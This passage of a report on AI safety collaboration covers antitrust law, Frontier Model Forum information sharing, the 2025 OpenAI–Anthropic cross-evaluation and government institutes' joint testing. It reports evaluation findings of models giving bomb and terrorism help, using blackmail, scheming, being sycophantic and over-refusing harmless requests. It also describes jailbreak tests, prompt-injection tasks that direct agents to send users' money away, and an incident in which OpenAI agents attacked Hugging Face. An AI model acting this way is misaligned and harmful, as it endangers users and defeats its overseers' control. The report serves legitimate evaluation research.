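The first proposal is to extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Under this law, courts must judge contracts for joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies can limit any damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. Felstead thinks the Act already covers much joint testing, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. He would allow an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review. The law firm Holland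 & Knight agrees in *AI Pacing Agreements* that the present law only partly protects companies that coordinate their pace.

The second would help an exchange like the Forum's more directly. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. Felstead supports a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would create a similar exemption for sharing information about risks from frontier models, which would protect an exchange of warnings. The institute also proposes letting the agencies seek a court order against anticompetitive conduct.

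Congress has extended the cybersecurity law only to 11 December 2026, but a defence bill that the House has passed would extend it through 2035. In early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Those guidelines presumed some collaborations to be lawful, for instance when the companies' combined market share was 20% or less, or, for research, when at least three independent efforts could substitute for the joint one. Felstead expects neither test to help the leading AI developers much, so restoring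 the old guidelines would not be enough.

Felstead's last suggestion relies on an existing procedure. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan, and the department will say that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. He suggests that fear of the third answer may explain why AI developers had not used the procedure. Even a favourable reply describes only the department's present intention.

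Guidance also leaves companies open to private lawsuits. Felstead cites the FTC's statement that businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust suits. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), a shorter version of his argument, calls legislation the cleanest solution but guidance the more immediate one.

### The agencies' position in late 2026

On 23 February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC invited comments on possible new guidelines, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). Among other things, the FTC asked whether information and data sharing needed more guidance. The comment period ended in late May, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ, FTC Must Update Antitrust Guidelines to Uphold Sherman Act* (2026). In July, aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* noted that the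 agencies had issued no replacement guidelines. In September, the Justice Department was reportedly still considering guidance on AI safety.

In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quoted Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. Asked about a data exchange among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, he declined to discuss the case but said his division monitored the issue in AI.

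The debate widened in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an antitrust waiver. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reported that the waiver would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worried the waiver could strengthen the largest firms.

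Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the agencies' response. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, by then in charge of the antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. He also cited a 2014 joint statement in which the agencies said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat data were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

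According to the Mondaq article, exchanges about specific vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incidents and defences resemble the cyber exchanges that the agencies accepted in 2014, while discussions of release dates, training investment or the pace of development come closer to an agreement on output. Most of what the Forum has described sharing would fall into the first, safer category. However, the officials' remarks are not formal guidance and do not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

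Lehane said OpenAI did not think it needed a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meserole told Congress that effective sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control laws allow. Some companies want much more than guidance. Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

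Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption, which would cover sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported that the proposal had been added to the annual defence bill. The exemption would protect much of the Forum's information sharing but would not authorise a joint slowdown.

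### How companies scored before the agreement

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to share information about risks with governments and other companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the companies' own public documents showed they had kept them.

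The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and collected evidence up to 31 December 2024, three months before the Forum announced its agreement. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

Four of the indicators concerned information sharing:

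| Indicator | Companies that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 | 56.3% |
| Shares information with government | 2 of 16 | 12.5% |
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| The forum or mechanism shares information on risks | 7 of 16 | 43.8% |

The perfect score was easy to get because membership in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium was enough, and all 16 companies belonged to it. For the last indicator, the researchers did not assume that consortium members shared information on risks. Only seven companies met it, largely because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing with government, because they had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

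These scores therefore reflect which arrangements companies had joined more than what they supplied. They may also be too low, since a company that shared information confidentially and published nothing about it would score zero.

Across all 30 indicators, the Forum's six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. This is weak evidence that joining made them more responsible. The Forum requires members to publish risk guidelines and support outside evaluations, and Wang and colleagues give companies credit for similar behaviour, so its members could be expected to score well anyway. Amazon and Meta had also been members for only about seven months when the evidence period ended.

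### Whether members share only what costs them little

A company that may always decline to share has a reason to share information only when it expects to gain more in return than it loses by sharing. If every member reasons this way, the exchange will consist mostly of information that members don't much mind giving away.

The publicly known examples mostly fit this prediction. Before the agreement, the Forum tested information sharing with briefings on material that members were already publishing, including jailbreaks from Anthropic and threat reports from OpenAI. The companies had accepted the drawbacks of disclosure when they chose to publish, so briefing competitors added very little to those drawbacks.

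The exchange Assefi was asked about in April 2026 concerned adversarial distillation, in which outsiders train a cheaper model on the outputs of someone else's in breach of its terms of use. OpenAI confirmed that it was sharing information on this through the Forum, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation cost American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. Stopping it could also help safety, because copied models may lack the original's safeguards, but the companies had good commercial reasons to cooperate regardless.

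A company that has found a jailbreak and protected its own model loses little by sharing the jailbreak, which may greatly help a competitor whose model has the same weakness. The jailbreak repositories could well be useful in this way, so the agreement may be worth having even if members share only information they lose little by disclosing.

Stronger evidence against the claim would be a member reporting a flaw in its own model before fixing it, or reporting a dangerous ability in a model it had not yet released. The agreement's categories would allow both, but the Forum has not published an example of either. The phrase "enhanced safety protocols" is too vague to show whether a company gave up anything valuable.

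Competition law may also discourage members from sharing commercially sensitive information, such as details of an unreleased model, which are valuable to rivals and more legally sensitive than a known jailbreak. If members rarely share such details, outsiders cannot tell whether the cause is the voluntary rule or caution about competition law.

The Forum has answered the doubt only indirectly. In its February update, it said that members had "successfully shared the covered information" and that this had helped them make their models safer and more secure. Meserole told Congress that exchanges should prioritise meaningful, actionable information over volume. One warning about a serious flaw may indeed be worth more than hundreds of reports of minor jailbreaks.

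But the Frontier Model Forum gave no figures or detailed cases, and its board consists of employees of the companies whose conduct is in question. The Forum has good reasons to keep the reports' contents secret, since a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. It could, however, publish how many reports concerned unfixed flaws and how many concerned unreleased models without describing any of them. Readers could test the claim much better with those two numbers than with the Forum's present assurances.

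## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, each company decides which flaws in its own models to report. In the summer of 2025, two of the Forum's members, OpenAI and Anthropic, went further and looked for flaws in each other's models.

When a project has only two members, most decision rules let either one stop it. Under consensus, a company can do this by sustaining an objection, and under an opt-out rule it can do so by declining to take part, which leaves the other without a partner. A majority vote also needs both companies, since one vote out of two is not more than half.

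Using the payoffs from the five-developer example, each participant in a two-member project gains 2 − c, where c is its cost, so each has reason to join only if its cost is below 2. Neither company can free-ride by staying out, because there would then be no results to read. But a project can fail even when it would benefit the two companies overall. If the costs are 1 and 2.5, they would gain 0.5 between them, but the one with the higher cost would lose 0.5 and refuse. The other could pay it to take part, or they could narrow the project until both costs are low enough, though a narrower test would also teach them less. OpenAI and Anthropic settled on fairly narrow terms.

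### The terms of the 2025 exercise

The companies ran the exercise in early summer and published separate reports on 27 August 2025. Anthropic's report is *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's report (OpenAI, 2025) has a similar title.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
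| Access | OpenAI's public API | Anthropic's public API |
| Safeguards | OpenAI relaxed some filters outside the models | Anthropic relaxed some filters outside the models |
| Main areas | Help with misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Obeying higher-priority instructions, jailbreaks, false statements of fact, scheming (such as lying about a forbidden action) |

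Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

Any paying developer could already query these models. Under the agreement, the companies also relaxed filters that would have interfered with the tests and shared their findings with each other before publication. In return, each had to let a competitor see how its models behaved with weaker safeguards. Neither had to share unreleased models, such as GPT-5, which was not yet public when Anthropic ran its tests.

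OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models on equal terms, but they could not examine the same things. OpenAI's report includes long passages of Opus 4's reasoning, whereas Anthropic could not use any evaluation that depends on reading a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because it was incompatible with the API that Anthropic's tools best supported. A consortium that promises its members equal access would therefore need to specify what each tester can see.

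Unfamiliarity with the other company's models also affected the results. Anthropic ran many of its tests in a text-only setup built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Bowman and colleagues attribute these errors almost entirely to their own setup. Without that explanation, a reader might have mistaken them for a weakness in OpenAI's models.

### What the companies found

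The results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports appeared, and both companies have released newer models since.

For its broadest test, Anthropic used a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. This model played the user in thousands of simulated conversations, and another copy of Claude scored the replies. When their instructions encouraged them to cooperate, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with harmful requests, including those for bomb recipes and advice on planning terrorist attacks. A simple, direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more.

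The reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's best models on most of the tests, and it was the only model from either company that did not struggle with sycophancy. It also refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a separate set of fictional scenarios designed to tempt models into harmful acts, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios to run them on these two models, so it warned against comparing their figures directly with those for other models.

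OpenAI's tests gave Claude a mixed record:

- On one test of keeping a password secret, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both had perfect scores, as did o3.
- On a jailbreak test with 60 forbidden questions, each asked in roughly 20 ways, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff checked many of the apparent failures by hand and attributed most of the gap to mistakes by the automatic grader.
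- On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer as often as 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often but gave more false answers.
- On scheming, OpenAI ran 13 simulated tasks 100 times each. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

Both companies warned against precise comparisons. A test built to expose one model's weaknesses may miss another's. OpenAI had developed almost all of the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems.

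Later accounts may leave out such warnings. A year later, Mint repeated a summary that described Anthropic's models as more likely to deceive testers and OpenAI's as more likely to help with dangerous requests. Anthropic's report supports the claim about dangerous requests for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but not for o3. The claim about deception is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that scheming rates hardly differed between the two companies' models. Each company had accepted the risk that others would simplify its results in this way when it agreed to the exercise.

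### How they arranged publication

Each company wrote its own report, so there was no joint text for either to delay. They exchanged results before release, which Anthropic says was meant to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings about how to use either company's models. In describing the arrangements, neither company mentions a right to approve, delay or withhold the other's report.

OpenAI and Anthropic may still have restrained each other informally, since each knew when deciding whether to publish an embarrassing finding that the other had findings about its models too. The published reports show little sign of such restraint, as each criticizes both companies' models. However, readers cannot see what either company left out.

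The companies differed on how much work the exercise took. OpenAI found the evaluations "overall straightforward to run", though it wanted more standard tools for next time. Bowman and colleagues wrote that direct coordination "demands substantial logistical investment" and expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought publishing evaluation materials for anyone to use could be easier to scale. Publishing also avoids the two-member problem, because a developer can run a published test without its competitor's agreement. However, the developer still cannot relax the competitor's filters.

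### The unconfirmed agreement of 2026

The companies later discussed a more formal arrangement, which The Information reported on 21 September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, the story relied on a person with direct knowledge of the talks. The proposed contract would have been legally binding, provided API access to commercial models, excluded unreleased models, and banned keeping data.

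Either company could end the project by refusing until both had signed a binding contract. After that, a company that cut off its competitor's access might have been in breach, depending on the contract's terms for leaving. Press accounts of the proposal do not describe those terms, any penalties or the rules for publication.

The ban on retaining data could have made publication harder. Each 2025 report quotes the other company's models at length. If "data" included the models' answers, testers could not have kept the transcripts they would need to support a finding the other company disputed.

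The restriction to commercial models would also have limited what the tests could prevent, since a tester would find a flaw only after customers had begun using the model. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, went further on 15 September by proposing that competing laboratories review each other's models before release, according to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a summary of the story by the South Korean broadcaster SBS.

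Reports conflict on what happened to the deal. Mint and *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as continuing, while *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said the companies had abandoned the deal. SBS reported that the talks took place early in 2026 and that lawyers were then working to finalise the agreement, but said it was unclear whether the companies had finalised it before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

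The evidence favours the view that the talks are over. The Information wrote in its headline that the companies "neared" a deal, and its introduction places the idea in "the recent past". Mint and Rai both relied on The Information and offered no separate evidence that talks were still going on. Ehsan bases his claim on a podcast, *The AI Daily Brief*, which he quotes as reporting that the deal "was abandoned for unknown reasons". This is plausible but second-hand, and neither company has confirmed it. Both declined to comment to The Information, so there is no public confirmation of a signed agreement and no official reason for the lack of one.

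Ehsan suggests two possible reasons of his own, one of which is fear that the competitor doing the testing would distill the models. This seems a weak explanation, since the proposal covered models that any customer could already query, and it would have stopped the tester from keeping data.

His other suggestion is legal liability. If a competitor warns a company about a flaw and the company releases the model anyway, the warning becomes evidence that it knew of the danger. Musk has said the liability in such a case "would be enormous". This explanation is more convincing, although a warning from an independent evaluator would be much the same evidence, and OpenAI has since signed agreements with four of them. Competition law may also have worried the companies, but the consumer lawsuit that Stan (2026) describes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* came months after the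 reported talks.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Embedded evaluators are outside evaluators who work inside a developer's offices and can see much more than an API user. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reports that the companies were less generous in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

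The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a competitor. They discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If that ban applied to whole organisations, developers could end up competing for a small number of experienced evaluators, such as METR, which has worked with both companies.

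Trade secrets are hard to separate from evidence about safety. Suppose an evaluator concludes that OpenAI's monitoring system would miss a certain kind of misbehaviour. To persuade readers, the evaluator may need to explain how the system works, which OpenAI could reasonably consider confidential. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

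Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said it had made clear in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they publish. It said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides built a working relationship.

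OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

These replies do not fully contradict the report. Anthropic openly claims a right of approval over new evaluators, and readers would have the least experience judging those evaluators' reports. OpenAI's stated position is less strict than the written approval required in its 2025 contract excerpts, but it still depends on who decides what counts as confidential. A contract seen by Reuters bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

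When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI influenced their work without having a veto. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

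METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting, editing and redactions. This is better evidence of self-restraint than METR's single deletion from its earlier review, because the evaluators described the pressure themselves.

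A competitor testing OpenAI's models would face less of this pressure, since its work does not depend on OpenAI's invitations. But it would profit from making OpenAI look bad, so readers would have a different reason to doubt its findings.

More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter in which evaluators call for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that leading AI executives signed in September included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work. The parties to each contract therefore have to decide who may redact a finding and whether a developer may withdraw its results, as some benchmarks allow.

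### OpenAI's separate contracts with four evaluators

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that reach well beyond the commercial models covered by the proposed deal with Anthropic. ITPro describes a different task for each:

- Apollo will study selected models, including some unreleased ones, to judge whether they could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
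- METR will carry out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after their main training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

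These contracts are separate, so METR could continue if Apollo withdrew, whereas either OpenAI or Anthropic could have ended their mutual tests. The evaluators also have no competing models to protect. But OpenAI chose all four and controls the access they need. If it refuses access, none of them can respond by withholding a model that OpenAI wants to test.

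## Joint testing by the government AI institutes' network

Unlike the evaluators in OpenAI's programme, the network of government institutes has needed little permission from developers for its three joint tests, because most of the models it chose were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run them.

The government AI institutes' network is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Like other voluntary consortia, the Network cannot compel its members.

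### Founding texts and decision rules

The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), calls the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) the Network's founding document. Ten countries and the EU endorsed it in May 2024. They stated their intention to share information about models "as appropriate" and to exchange or jointly create evaluations "where appropriate", which leaves each to judge what is appropriate. The statement contains no voting rule and no duty to participate. It also did not determine membership, since Germany and Italy endorsed it but were not among the initial members, and Kenya became a member without having endorsed it.

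All ten members agreed on a mission statement before their first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. The US became the first chair, and members planned to discuss governance and structure at the meeting. The Network's public documents do not set out what they decided, so it is unclear who must approve a joint test, whether members take part by default, and who must agree before results are published. The European Space Agency's treaty, by contrast, gives its members an explicit right to stay out of some programmes.

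The Network confirmed its new name at a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change of focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK government expected the coordinator to help shape work on measurement but did not mention any authority over the other members.

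### The three exercises

| | Pilot | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results presented | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (cybersecurity) |
| Other participants | Other members gave input | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, UK | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
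| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two in each strand, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |

Two Australian Government papers list different leads from the exercises' own reports, which the table follows. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the UK as leads of the multilingual exercise, and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names the same three for the agent exercise.

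#### The pilot

The pilot mainly tested how the institutes could work together. Teams from the three lead institutes met weekly in October and November 2024 and ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks (standard sets of questions). The Network acknowledged in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* that at least two of these benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about a leading model.

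On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the American team measured 96.4% and the Singaporean team 89.9%, although both had given the model the same eight worked examples. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's answer and how much text it let the model write while reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

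The scores also differed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The UK team recorded 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. This time the teams had deliberately used different prompts. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. All three scores were legitimate, but they measured the model's performance under different prompts.

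Only the US ran the remaining benchmark, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Members discussed the results and concluded that working with native speakers could make such tests fairer.

#### The multilingual exercise

Native speakers had a much larger part in the next exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. The full English set had 699 prompts, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and sent the answers to the other institutes, which each assessed one to three languages. A third AI model also graded the answers so that the institutes could compare its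 grades with those given by people.

Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway, which is hard to label as simply safe or unsafe. The institutes discussed such cases as they worked and added a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither. They also concluded that prompts need to be adapted to the culture, not just translated, and that people still had to check the AI grader.

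#### The agent exercise

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps. In the strand on leaks and fraud, Singapore tested two agents with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

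*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of the 158 English tasks. Most came from public benchmarks. Kenya wrote 10 new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and France contributed 13 from the AgentDojo benchmark.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, one agent behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language and the other in at most 35%. The best rates in the earlier multilingual exercise were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. The two AI graders disagreed with human assessors in about 23% and 28% of cases and were usually too lenient.

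In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two other models on two sets of hacking tasks. The three testers began with the same settings and then varied them. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process in one attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. However, agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate what they could do.

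### Who ran the tests

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined every member's documented role in the three exercises. The leads ran the models each time and built the tools for analysing the results. Several other members also ran some tests. Kenya and Canada have no documented part in running any model.

Kenya's role grew between the two later exercises, from assessing and analysing answers in Kiswahili to writing its own tasks. Four non-lead members had a substantial part in designing the agent exercise, and Kenya was the only one of them that did not also run models. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and set the framework for scoring them. Adan and colleagues regard this as a lack of control, because a member that supplies tasks and translations still cannot choose what to test, or repeat the test later, on its own. They also found that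 the AI graders in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belongs to the Network, and Kenya had little control over the graders, although it was the member best able to spot their errors in Kiswahili.

The evidence comes from published reports, which may describe the leads' work more fully than anyone else's. It also can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Canada is wealthy, so lack of money alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. Canada may have preferred to specialise in translation and analysis.

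The division of work also affects how easily members can catch mistakes. The pilot's most useful discovery came from three institutes running the same test and getting different answers. In the multilingual exercise, Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones, but only Singapore tested the other eight languages. Software differences had lowered Singapore's mathematics score in the pilot. If its software had misread Korean answers in the multilingual exercise, there would have been no second set of results to check against. Human assessors would probably have noticed some mistakes, and Singapore made the datasets and metrics public. For the cybersecurity strand, the institutes returned to a method closer to the pilot's, with three members running the same baseline before they tried variations.

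### The absence of the United States

The US helped lead the pilot but is not named as a participant in the published reports of the two later exercises. The evidence is clearer for the agent exercise than for the multilingual one.

Neither Vij and colleagues nor the Australian Government lists the US as a participant in the February 2025 multilingual exercise. But Adan and colleagues counted 29 records of participation across the three exercises, one fewer than if all ten members had joined every exercise. They attribute the missing record to the US absence from the agent exercise, so they must have counted the US as a participant in February. They describe the February exercise as covering cybersecurity as well as languages, so the US may have joined a part that the multilingual report does not cover.

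Seah and colleagues, UK AISI and the Australian Government all omit the US from their lists of participants in the agent exercise, and Adan and colleagues state that it did not take part. None of them gives a reason for its absence.

One possible reason is a change in the US institute's work. In June 2025, a month before the Network published the agent results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick assigned the institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to develop guidelines on AI security and help industry write voluntary standards. CAISI may have had other priorities or too few staff. No public source connects the two events, and the US may equally have disliked the design or never intended to join.

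The Network has not published whether its exercises are opt-in or opt-out, so we have no basis for calling the absence an opt-out. CAISI did not leave the Network. It hosted the Network's San Diego meeting in December 2025 and planned to remain active in its discussions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

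The agent exercise shows that the network's nine other members can carry out a project without the US, but not whether the US had to approve the project first or could have blocked it.

Members could read the reports without taking part. In the example of the five developers, that was enough to make participants leave one by one. Nine members took part here anyway, probably in part because they had no models of their own at risk, so participation took mainly staff time. Taking part also let many of them have the models tested in their own languages. The US had less to gain from this because every exercise included English.

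### What the members agreed in early 2026

In February 2026, the Network published the results of its discussions in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus among members and five examples of questions that remained open after they talked with industry.

Members agreed that evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before running it
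- report their methods so that others can repeat the work
- choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
- check the quality of their results, even with limited resources
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- show how uncertain the results are and design tests that reflect real use
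- consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these are hard to imagine anyone opposing. The open questions mostly begin where an agreed principle would start to restrict what an evaluator does:

| Members agree that | They left open |
|---|---|
| An evaluation needs a clear objective | Whether it also needs a risk model, an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm |
| Evaluators should be open about their methods | What they should withhold so that others cannot reproduce dangerous abilities |
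| Report templates help | How flexible the templates should be |
| Quality checks matter even when resources are limited | What to do first when there isn't enough money, time or staff for everything |
| Evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models | How to do it |

The general principles are still somewhat demanding, since the Network's own earlier reports would not fully meet them. Vij and colleagues based their results on a single run in each language, which gives little idea of how much the scores would vary between runs. Seah and colleagues did not name the models in the agent exercise, so an outsider cannot repeat it exactly.

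NIST called the consensus "preliminary" and limited it to automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers, while UK AISI presented the list as applying to evaluations more generally. NIST also noted that the consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, including a draft guide CAISI had recently released for public comment.

### The Seoul meeting

The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, where it announced its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document builds on the American draft and offers much more specific advice than the February list.

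Evaluators often try several prompts to find out what a model can do. If they choose the best prompt using the same questions on which they report the final score, the score may be too high. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% of the total for refining the prompts, and 20–30% for the final test. Evaluators should not look at the final set until they have finished refining the prompts.

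This advice applies to the pilot's disagreement over SQuAD2.0. The Network recommends scoring every model's answers in the same way, but allowing prompts to differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. It also recommends that evaluators record what they changed and why. It did not decide whether the American or British prompts were right, and members could accept its advice without giving up their own methods. The advice also makes scientific sense, because the best prompt depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

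The guidance does not cover red-teaming, agents, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also does not explain how to create a new evaluation or interpret the results. The Network said it had started with automated tests because new evaluators would probably run these first, and that later publications might address the other areas.

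Individual members took up three of the five open questions, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes:

- Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, and recommended realistic test environments and a mixture of human and automated grading.
- Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, while withholding details such as datasets on biological weapons or successful jailbreaks.
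- France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, then start with a light test and go further only if it finds something.

UK AISI mentioned no similar papers on risk models or report templates. A member that publishes under its own name can take a position without first persuading the other nine, but that position is not the Network's. Part of the French question is still open in the joint guidance because members have not agreed which steps evaluators with few resources should put first.

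After Seoul, members planned to work on further shared practices, particularly for testing agents. Adan and colleagues found no published joint testing exercise after the one in July 2025.

### Scientific uncertainty and the need to agree

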